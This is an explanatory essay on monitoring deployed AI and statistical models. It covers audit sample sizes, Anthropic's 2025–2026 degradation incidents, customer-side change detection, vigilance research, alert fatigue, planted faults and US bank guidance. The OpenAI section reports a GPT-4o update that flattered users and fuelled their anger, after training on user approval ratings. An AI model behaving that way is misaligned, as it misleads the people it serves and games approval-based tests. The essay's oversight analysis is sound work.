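About 250 cases give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent accuracy, with a false alarm rate of about 5 percent. A model that is still 90 percent accurate makes 25 errors in 250 cases on average, and the auditor raises an alarm at about 33. A model that has fallen to 85 percent makes 37 or 38 on average and reaches 33 about four times in five. The approximate formula for the number of cases is

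n = [(1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) ÷ (p − q)]²

where p is the old accuracy and q is the new one. The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection.

| Old accuracy | New accuracy | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | about 70 |
| 90% | 85% | about 250 |
| 90% | 88% | about 1,500 |
| 99% | 98% | about 800 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | about 8,000 |

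If a radiologist needs five minutes per X-ray, 250 cases take about 21 hours. Most hospitals can afford that every few months, and a bad model would cost them much more.

Measuring rare errors requires experts to review many cases, because the model got most of them right. The first, fourth and last rows of the table each show the number of errors doubling, but the sample needed grows from 70 to 8,000. Missed diagnoses are even harder to measure. If 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease and a model flags 900 patients, including 160 of the 200, the 40 it misses are among the 9,100 unflagged patients. A random sample of 250 unflagged patients would contain about one of them. To test whether sensitivity had fallen from 90 to 85 percent, the experts would need about 250 patients who have the disease. Because only 2 percent of patients have it, they would need to read about 12,500 records.

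Small groups cause the same difficulty. If 5 percent of patients belong to a minority group, a random sample of 250 patients contains about 12 of them, and getting 250 would take a sample of about 5,000. If its records show who belongs to the group, the hospital can instead sample 250 members directly and give them less weight when it calculates overall accuracy. This still requires 250 cases per group, and testing ten groups at a 5 percent significance level each would produce at least one false alarm in about 40 percent of audits.

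The sample also has to change as the population changes, as Kore and colleagues point out. If a model is 90 percent accurate for men and 80 percent for women, and 90 percent of patients are men, overall accuracy is 89 percent. If the proportions reverse, it falls to 81 percent, but an auditor who keeps reviewing 90 men and 10 women will still report 89 percent. Input monitoring is useful here because it can detect the change in the patient mix, even when it can't show whether accuracy has changed.

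Experts make mistakes too. If they are wrong in 5 percent of yes-or-no cases, independently of the model, a model that is 90 percent accurate will appear 86 percent accurate. The hospital should therefore compare each audit with an earlier one that used the same method. It should also hide the model's answers from the experts so that they don't simply agree with it.

Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for labels. Alarms are a sensible trigger for extra audits, but a hospital that audits only after an alarm will never check a model whose inputs look normal. Routinely auditing a small sample would fill that gap. At 20 cases a week, the sample would reach 250 cases in about three months, and a sequential test would let staff check the running result every week.

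An audit works only if the right answer already exists and an expert can find it. A radiologist can reread last week's X-ray, but a doctor reading a treated patient's chart may be unable to tell whether sepsis would have developed without treatment. Nobody can tell in July which borrowers will default by the following July. The lender could check 250 recent applications against payslips and bank statements, which would reveal a broken income field but not a rise in the risk of default.

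## A language model service that got worse while its tests passed

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Organisations use these models to summarise insurance claims, sort complaints or draft decisions. Many pay a developer to use its model, sending text and receiving answers through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. These customers can't inspect the model, the computers it runs on, or the changes engineers make to either.

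In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of answers from Claude, a family of models made by the US company Anthropic. None changed the models themselves. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, explains the faults in more technical detail than the company usually shares.

### Three faults in one month

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and runs it on three kinds of chip.

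| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September, later on some platforms | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Wrong choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published |

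The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread work across servers unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers. The share of misdirected requests peaked on 31 August. On Amazon's service it never exceeded 0.18 percent.

The second came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally made the model give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Willison quotes an earlier notice about a decline in Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours and ended on 28 August. The dates match this fault, so Anthropic had probably fixed it for Opus 4.1 while Sonnet 4 users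 kept getting corrupted answers for five more days.

The third fault was in how the software picks the next token, which it does by ranking the candidates by probability and choosing at random among the most likely. On TPUs, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token sometimes dropped off the list. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding another bug. A fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain models and when the chips handled certain numbers of requests together. The bug's behavior could also change when engineers turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic switched to an exact method that is slightly less efficient.

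Users noticed the decline first and began complaining in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and uncovered all three faults. It found the third in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change that caused it there on 4 September. User reports about Opus 3 then led Anthropic to reverse the change in that model on 12 September.

### How an average hides a partial fault

Suppose a model answers 90 percent of requests correctly, and a fault lowers that to 50 percent for 1 percent of requests. Overall accuracy becomes

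0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 50 = 89.6 percent

which is a drop of only 0.4 points. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were, but the table applies the same assumption to its published shares. The last column uses the formula for labelled audits from the previous section, with an 80 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent false alarm rate.

| Share of requests with the fault | Overall accuracy | Test questions needed |
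|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (peak on Amazon's service) | 89.93% | about 1.1 million |
| 0.8% (early August) | 89.68% | about 55,000 |
| 1% | 89.6% | about 35,000 |
| 16% (worst hour) | 83.6% | about 160 |

A test with a few hundred questions would therefore have missed the first fault for most of August. Scores on small tests also vary when the model hasn't changed, because models choose tokens partly at random. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran the same 150 maths problems ten times on one unchanged model. Accuracy ranged from 81.3 to 86.0 percent, and 22 percent of the pairs of runs differed by at least 3 percentage points. Comparing the runs problem by problem gave no false alarms, so it is a better way to read a small test. However, this was one software firm's experiment with one model.

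Testing the misconfigured servers separately would have made the fault obvious. With accuracy down to 50 percent, an eight-question test that raised an alarm at three or more wrong answers would detect it about 86 percent of the time. A provider with 100 groups of servers could put 20 questions to each group and raise an alarm at seven or more wrong answers. Each round would take 2,000 questions in total and catch a bad group 94 percent of the time, with a false alarm in about one round in four.

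Results also need to be broken down by chip and by task, because the second fault occurred only on TPUs and a fault that ruins computer code may leave summaries intact. Five routes, three chips and ten tasks make 150 combinations, so testing each with 20 questions takes only 3,000 questions.

The effect also varied between users. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so one person could have a bad conversation while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. That can happen even when only a small share of requests is misrouted. If 0.8 percent of conversations go wrong, someone who starts 45 of them has a 30 percent chance of at least one bad one.

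### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the faults

Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them to small groups first. It says its evaluations didn't capture the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a test is scored only on the final answer, Claude gets full credit after recovering, even if a user saw it go wrong and start again. Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. It wasn't running quality tests continuously on its live systems, where the misrouting happened.

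Complaints were a better signal, but hard to interpret. Willison points out that people often complain that a model has got worse when it hasn't. A participant at a NIST workshop told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore automated feedback requests unless they are unhappy. A provider therefore always has some complaints and can't easily tell how many would indicate a real fault. In this case, three faults with different symptoms affected different models at different rates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's server change, because the change looked routine.

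Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. The rules are sensible because people tell chatbots very private things, but they hid many of the bad answers that engineers needed to reproduce. Software can run some checks without showing anyone the text, and Anthropic has added one of these, a test for unexpected characters, to its release process. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on live systems, and debugging tools that protect privacy.

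### The problem returns in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more causes of decline:

- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began deleting Claude's old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
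- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude worse at programming. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the deletion bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3 percent drop.

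The changes from 2025 seem to have worked only partly. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API and the systems that run the model were unaffected this time, which suggests it had become better at checking its servers. But its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce a decline that users had noticed, and it again struggled to separate their reports from normal variation. The new faults were in the software between the model and the user, where continuous tests of the servers would not have found them.

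Anthropic also wrote in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be accurate about the models, but in the March change Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed, and it had already found slightly lower intelligence at the medium setting in internal tests. It did announce the change inside the program. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

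An outright failure is much easier to spot. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records a fault on 27 November 2026 that made requests return errors. Anthropic announced a fix six minutes after its first public notice.

### The flattering update at OpenAI

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, to every user. This time the model itself had changed. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

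OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The offline tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't name flattery as the problem, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

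A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the update, and the A/B test's measures included the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval is likely to do well on a test of approval whether or not its answers are good. Breaking the results down by server would have revealed nothing either. The testers' impressions were vague but depended less on what the training had rewarded.

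OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to announce subtle updates as well as large ones.

### What a customer could have caught

An insurer that uses a rented model to decide which claims a person should read has several ways to protect itself. (A US bank would have to work out its own checks too, since the guidance for banks on models excludes generative AI.)

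If the provider offers fixed, dated versions of the model, the insurer can ask for one instead of the latest version. That should protect it from an update like OpenAI's. It would not have protected against Anthropic's faults in 2025, which were in the servers while the model version stayed the same. In 2026, Claude Code users would also have needed to keep the tool at one version and choose the amount of reasoning themselves.

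The model behind a service can change while its name stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 model services from ten providers hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). None were at OpenAI, and the study didn't cover Anthropic. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

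Customers can run a similar check using the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). It uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words, so that even a tiny change to the model makes one more likely. The method found eight lasting changes in 53 services over 23 days, one of which matched a provider's announcement that it had swapped in a different model. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents a year per service. They show that something has changed, but not whether the answers are worse. They are also poorly suited to detecting faults that affect only some requests. Each check uses 15 requests, so in early August 2025 it would have had about an 11 percent chance of including even one misrouted request.

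*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for partial changes by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. If a provider secretly sent 10 percent of requests to another model, the method detected it with 200 requests between 33 and 100 percent of the time in the four main comparisons. At 5 percent, the range was 9 to 95 percent. But the auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, so the method won't work for Claude.

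A private test set measures quality directly. The insurer could keep 500 old claims with agreed answers, hide them from the provider so nobody trains a model on them, and run them every week. If accuracy fell from 90 to 87 percent, each run would have about a 70 percent chance of detecting the drop. The test would almost certainly have missed the misrouting in early August, and would have caught it at its peak only if it ran at the right time. It would have caught OpenAI's update only if some cases invited flattery, such as an angry letter from a claimant who is plainly wrong.

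Comparing decision rates takes very little work and covers every request, but averages hide partial faults here too. If the model normally refers 20 percent of claims to a person and a faulty server refers 40 percent, a fault in 1 percent of requests raises the overall rate to only 20.2 percent. The insurer would do better to count errors that should almost never happen, such as answers in the wrong alphabet or in a format its software can't read. If a fault raised the frequency of these errors from one in 100,000 answers to one in 1,000, an insurer receiving 10,000 answers a day would see ten a day instead of one every ten days. A count like this could have revealed the corrupted output within a day or two, depending on how common it was.

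A contract clause requiring notice of changes would have covered OpenAI's update, which the company didn't announce in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Anthropic couldn't have given notice of faults it didn't know about, and customers notified of every server adjustment would soon stop reading the notices. A clause about what happens after the provider finds a fault might be more useful. Anthropic added Opus 3 to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), only on 12 September, more than two weeks after the suspected fault began. The notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, but an insurer would need to know which requests to recheck the affected claims.

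Staff who read the model's answers also need somewhere to report bad ones. Each report needs to include the full text, the time and permission to pass it to the provider. Such reports would probably have helped most with the Anthropic faults. The company credits users' specific examples with helping it find the causes in both years, and its engineers can read examples that customers choose to send. Reports are less useful for detecting flattery, because people seldom complain about an answer that agrees with them.

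## Whether people notice when an automatic system fails

Nurses at Michigan and users of Claude noticed trouble because they worked with those systems' answers all day. Someone who watches an automatic monitor sees much less of the model. The dashboard usually shows nothing wrong, and most of the alerts are false. Psychologists have studied jobs like this since the Second World War. Their best-known finding is that attention fades over time, but for a person watching a model, the rarity of faults and the demands of other work are probably bigger reasons for missing a problem.

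### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more submarines the longer they had been on watch, and the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial one step a second, and had to report when it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in 20 minutes. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch.

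Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break restored performance completely. A phone message urging people to try harder also improved it sharply, but telling them when to expect more signals made no difference.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, people detected about 85 percent of signals at the start and about 75 percent by the end. In the other two, the detection rate fell from around 70 percent to just over 50 percent. Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become less able to see the signal or more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or they may stop looking.

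Because attention fades, a European rule normally limits airport X-ray screening to 20 minutes, followed by at least ten minutes off, according to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security. But professional screeners tested for *Why stop after 20 minutes?* did an hour of simulated cabin baggage screening with no fall in performance, with or without breaks. The breaks only made them less distressed. A later trial with working screeners, summarised in CASRA's *News & Newsletter*, suggested that 30 to 40 minutes is feasible if people can stop early when their concentration wanes.

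Mackworth's result is a poor guide to how well a trained analyst will do, partly because analysts usually check a dashboard between meetings rather than watch one dial for two hours.

### Reliable automation and rare targets

An experiment published in 1993 comes closer to the analyst's situation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people watch for failures in an automated system whose reliability was constant for some people and varied for others. When people had other tasks to do as well, as most people who oversee a model do, those with the constant automation were detecting substantially fewer failures after about 20 minutes. When people had nothing else to do, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability was constant.

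Rare faults are also harder to find than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. Some of these misses may be motor errors, because people who have pressed "nothing there" hundreds of times press it too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation in some circumstances. But trained radiologists and airport officers also miss more targets when targets are rare.

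People are worse at spotting very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

This finding probably applies to model monitoring better than Mackworth's does, because it holds for professionals and doesn't depend on a long watch. But a screener who looks in the right place can see a gun in an X-ray, while concept drift may leave no trace in anything the analyst can see. The experiments therefore show how people do in the easier case, when the evidence is on the screen.

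### How large a decline people notice

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, they first learned how reliable the aid was (75 or 90 percent), then checked 100 more of its answers and pressed a button if they thought it had got worse. Its reliability had either stayed the same or fallen by 5 or 10 percentage points.

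After 40 answers, the aid had to lose about 10 percentage points before half of the people reported a failure. After 100 answers, a loss of 4.6 points was enough if the aid had started at 90 percent, and 2.5 points if it had started at 75 percent.

That seems to suggest that people watch a mediocre aid more carefully. But the fitted model also gives the chance that a typical participant reported a failure within 100 answers, including when nothing had changed:

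| Real loss of reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the weaker aid were quicker to report failures, but they also raised more false alarms, which accounts for much of their apparent advantage.

The people with the better aid did quite well, about as well as a simple rule that raised an alarm at 15 errors in 100. If the errors were random, that rule would detect the 5-point loss 54 percent of the time, with a 7 percent chance of a false alarm. The main limit on their performance may have been the small number of answers, which they could not have overcome by concentrating harder.

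The participants could see whether each answer was right, and they knew that the experiment was about decline. A model's overseer usually lacks both advantages, as a loan officer does on the day of the loan. Even so, the result is a reason to show people running totals instead of single cases, and Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise past performance and trends.

### Forty false alarms a day

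An automatic test can do the counting, but someone has to investigate its alarms. Suppose an organisation has 200 models with 20 inputs each, and tests every input daily for drift with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. That makes 4,000 tests a day and, when nothing is wrong, an average of 40 false alarms, which take ten hours to investigate at 15 minutes each.

If each of the 200 models develops one harmful fault a year, and the right alarm goes off that day, the queue gains about one real alert every two days, and roughly one alert in 74 is real. Real faults are then about as rare as targets were in Wolfe's hardest condition. If reviewers missed 30 percent of them, as Wolfe's participants did, they would miss 60 of the year's 200 faults even though they had opened the alerts.

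*Humans and Automation*, a 1997 review, found that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automation. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* calls this the cry-wolf effect and cites work showing that people can do better with an alarm than without one only if false alarms are fairly infrequent. For a 2022 study, Shreya Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who run machine-learning systems and heard about the same problem, which is known as alert fatigue: people stop reading alerts because so many are false.

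The organisation can cut the number of alarms, but doing so usually delays detection. The table compares some options for a moderate fault, which each daily test has a 50 percent chance of detecting, and for a fault twice as large. It assumes that chance errors on different days and in different inputs are unrelated.

| Rule | False alarms per day | Average time to detect a moderate fault | Average time to detect a large fault |
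|---|---|---|---|
| Test each input daily at 1% | 40 | 2 days | 1 day |
| The same, with one alert per model | 36 | 2 days | 1 day |
| Alert only after two bad days in a row | 0.4 | 6 days | 2 days |
| Test daily at 0.05% | 2 | 6 days | 1 day |
| Test weekly at 1%, using the whole week's data | 6 | 6 days | 5 days |

Grouping alerts by model barely helps with false alarms, because unrelated false alarms seldom occur on the same model on the same day. Grouping helps more with real faults. For example, if one supplier provides the income field for 50 models and the feed breaks, grouping by data source turns 50 alerts into one.

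Requiring two bad days in a row looks best for an organisation that can accept finding a large fault a day later. In practice it would give more than 0.4 false alarms a day, because a holiday weekend can produce two odd days for harmless reasons. Weekly testing is hard to recommend here because it takes as long as the stricter daily test to find a moderate fault, takes much longer to find a large one, and gives three times as many false alarms.

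Ranking alerts by possible harm changes which faults wait for review, but not the number of alerts. Suppose the original alert rule stays in place, staff can review ten alerts a day, and 20 of the 200 models could do serious harm. Those 20 produce about four alerts a day, so staff can read them all and find a moderate fault in one of those models after two days on average. If staff use their six remaining reviews on a random selection from the other roughly 36 alerts each day, a moderate fault in one of the other 180 models waits about 12 days. This trade is reasonable if the ranking reflects harm to people, measured for example by the number of patients or borrowers affected. Ranking by the size of the drift would often put harmless changes first.

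### When the monitor itself has stopped

An organisation that has got rid of its false alarms may not notice when a monitor stops working, because a working monitor also sends no alerts while the model is healthy. A password may have expired, a scheduled job may have failed, or the alerts may be going to someone who has left the organisation.

With the original settings, a single model would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of going 30 days without a false alarm. The false alarms therefore incidentally showed that the monitor was running, and a silent month would be a reason to suspect that it had stopped. With the stricter 0.05 percent test, the chance of a silent month is 74 percent, so silence gives little reason for suspicion.

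A proof-of-life signal, which engineers often call a heartbeat, shows that a monitor is still running. After each run, the monitor sends a short message to a separate system, which raises an alarm if the message doesn't arrive on time. People hear only about missing messages, so nobody has to read the ones that arrive. The receiving system should run on different servers, or one power failure could stop both.

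When the monitor reports that it has finished, the message should also include the number of cases checked, the date of the newest case and the values the monitor calculated, because a job can finish on time after reading an empty file or the same file as yesterday. If the monitor normally checks 3,000 applications a day and today it checked none, the receiving system can raise an alarm without any information about the model.

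Airport security in the United States shows what can happen without such a check. X-ray machines can project a fictional gun or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag, to keep screeners alert and measure how many threats they find. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this system in 2016. Its report, *Aviation Security*, describes software problems on new machines that left the function off for an extended period at some airports. In 2013, nearly 14 percent of airports sent headquarters no results. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, had no process for finding out whether every airport had reported. Some small airports sent none because they had no commercial flights for part or all of the period, but officials couldn't tell how many.

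### Planted faults

A heartbeat shows that a monitor is running, but not that it would detect a fault or that anyone would respond. The false threat images test whether the screener responds. A model's owner could plant faults to test both the monitor and the person responsible for responding to it.

The organisation would copy a day's data, put a fault into the copy and send it through the monitor, leaving the live decisions alone. It could multiply incomes by 12, or replace today's date with a fixed one, as in the Equifax error. The alert would go to the usual person by the usual route. Once that person had written down a conclusion, or a deadline had passed, the system would reveal that the fault was a test, before anybody suspended a working model. The alarm record would then show whether the alert arrived, how long the response took and whether the diagnosis was right.

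*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) contains the best recent evidence for planting targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 planted targets, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real ones without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 people and two possible targets, planting targets raised detection of real ones from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. Eye tracking showed that people were more likely to look at the target.

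In the second experiment, when every planted target was of one kind, people found more real targets of that kind but were no better at finding the other kind. An organisation that plants only broken income fields may likewise be training its staff to find only that fault. It should vary the faults it plants and include slow declines, which are harder to stage because they take weeks.

A fourth experiment suggested that planted targets help mainly by making people expect targets more often, and less through feedback. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment with airport officers that is consistent with this. The officers searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. Their detection improved in that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

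Wolfe's group, however, tried seven remedies for missed targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, that remedy also increased false alarms, unlike the planted targets that Becker and colleagues used. In breast screening, inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each scan, according to the title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. But a second reader is expensive, so a cheaper method that does equally well could still be worthwhile.

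People can also learn to recognise a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, point out that some projected threats look artificial, which could undermine the method. The TSA had a similar problem with tests in which people carried forbidden items through checkpoints. When an outside contractor ran the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had with local testers. Officials already suspected that the local tests weren't staying secret, and one small airport had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. So someone outside the monitoring team should choose the faults and when they occur.

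One planted fault a week would give about 50 results a year. If staff caught 45 of them, the measured detection rate would be 90 percent, and the true rate would probably be between roughly 78 and 97 percent. Fifty results are enough to judge a team, but not to compare individuals who handled ten each. All this evidence comes from visual search, so an organisation that tried planted faults in model monitoring would have to test whether the method works there.

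### Letting another AI read the alerts first

Language models can read logs, rerun a test and check whether other models that use the same data show the same change. It makes sense to let one sort through the 40 alerts before a person sees them. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated monitoring with human checks as an open question.

Suppose the AI reviewer dismisses 95 percent of false alarms and passes on 95 percent of real ones. People would then receive about two false alarms a day and one real alarm every other day. One alert in five would deserve attention instead of one in 74, making the job much more suitable for a person.

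But the AI reviewer would also dismiss ten real faults a year, and staff would struggle to find them because only about one in 1,400 dismissed alerts would be real. Staff who reread 20 dismissed alerts a week would find fewer than one real fault a year. Planting faults works far better. If staff put 200 planted faults through the reviewer and it dismissed 30, they'd know that its detection rate was nearer 85 percent than 95, at least for faults of that kind.

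The arrangement could also recreate the conditions of the 1993 experiment, in which people with other work to do missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A reviewer that relies on the same faulty data as the monitor may accept the monitor's mistakes, so one that can look up original payslips is more useful than one that can only reread the dashboard.

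People still have to decide which harms matter most and whether to suspend a model. They also have to look for faults that set off no alert, because an AI reviewer working through alerts will never see them.

### Whether oversight rules give false comfort

Many laws and policies address worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. As a result, Green argued, the requirement makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

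The experiments partly support the first step of this argument. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found that both experts and beginners rely too much on automation, and that training and instructions don't prevent them from following bad advice. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reports a 2026 experiment on telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among people who received guidance from an AI, those with a more positive attitude to AI did worse. Among people with human guidance, trust in humans made no difference. An organisation's keenest supporter of AI may therefore be a poor choice of overseer.

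There is some evidence that oversight can be improved. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. This finding doesn't fit easily with the 2010 review, and a warning may work better in an experiment than after more than a year in an office.

An overseer who catches a third of failures is better than none if the agency would have used the system anyway. But Green argues that the promise of oversight persuades an agency to use a system it would otherwise have rejected. Suppose a system would wrongly refuse 300 people a year without an overseer, and an overseer would correct 100 of those refusals. If the agency would have used the system anyway, oversight helps 100 people a year. If it adopted the system only because of the overseer, the system now wrongly refuses 200 people a year, and whether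 that is worse than the old process depends on how many mistakes the old process made.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. This seems right, and planting faults is one way to get that evidence. An agency that can show its staff caught 45 of 50 planted faults has a much better case than one that can show only a job title and a training certificate. Green's criticism is weaker against a rule that demands such results than against one that only requires a person to be present.

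### What an overseer needs

Time is the easiest need to calculate and probably the one organisations most often neglect. An analyst with two free hours a day can investigate eight alerts at 15 minutes each, so if a monitor sends 40 a day, 32 will go uninvestigated. The 1993 result also suggests setting aside a period when the analyst does nothing but monitor.

Expert overseers are better than beginners at telling a broken data feed from a change in the population, and can do it much faster. But expertise doesn't protect them from complacency, so seniority is not a reason to test someone less often.

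The overseer also needs information that doesn't come from the model. Someone who sees only the model's scores and explanations can check whether they are consistent, but not whether they are true. For the invented lender, useful information would include early missed payments and a small sample of applications checked against bank statements. In a hospital, it might be a doctor's review of patients the model didn't flag, since the sepsis alerts drew attention only to those it did.

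Whoever responds to an alarm needs the authority to suspend the model immediately. An analyst who must first get approval from three managers will wait for stronger evidence, and the delay will be longer at weekends. The organisation can make suspension less drastic by preparing a fallback, such as sending borderline cases to staff for a few days. It should also accept in advance that some suspensions will be unnecessary. Otherwise, after someone suspends a healthy model, staff will probably be unwilling to suspend another.

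Feedback on missed failures is the hardest to provide. *The vigilance decrement* notes that feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline in vigilance in Mackworth's experiments, but those volunteers could learn straight away that they had missed a signal. The lender's analyst might dismiss an alert in November and not learn until the following July that it was right, and then only if someone checks. When the outcomes arrive, someone should search the alarm record for alerts that staff dismissed before a real decline in the model's performance, and show them to the people who dismissed them.

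## Bank and federal agency rules in the United States

From 2011 to 2026, US bank examiners worked from guidance that told banks in some detail how to monitor their models. In April 2026, bank supervisors replaced it with a shorter text and said they would not criticise banks for failing to follow it. Federal agencies have binding rules for their own use of AI.

### What supervisors wanted from 2011

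In April 2011 the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, adopted it in 2017.

The guiding principle of the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was effective challenge, defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The challengers need incentives, competence and influence. A statistician whose manager earns a bonus for launching the model may be competent but lack the incentive to challenge it and the influence to get it changed.

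In the full text, the OCC (2011) told banks to start monitoring a model as soon as they put it into use, and to have procedures for responding to problems. Banks were to carry out several checks:

- process verification, which confirms that the inputs are still accurate and complete, that the code is correct, and that a log records every change to it;
- benchmarking, which compares the model's inputs and outputs with another source, such as a vendor's model or data from a credit bureau;
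- analysis of overrides, including the reasons for them and how they turned out;
- outcomes analysis, including back-testing;
- a review of each model at least once a year.

Process verification is the check most likely to have caught the Equifax error, since a code change caused it. A bank that bought the scores couldn't inspect Equifax's code, but it could have compared each week's Equifax scores with another bureau's scores for the same applicants and looked for a sudden change in the gap between the two.

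The yearly review would not have been enough for the invented lender, whose scorecard passed its January back-test after risk had already doubled. Under the 2011 guidance, banks with models that predict far ahead were to add "early warning" measures that start soon after launch, and still do the back-test later. The lender's chart of missed payments is one such measure.

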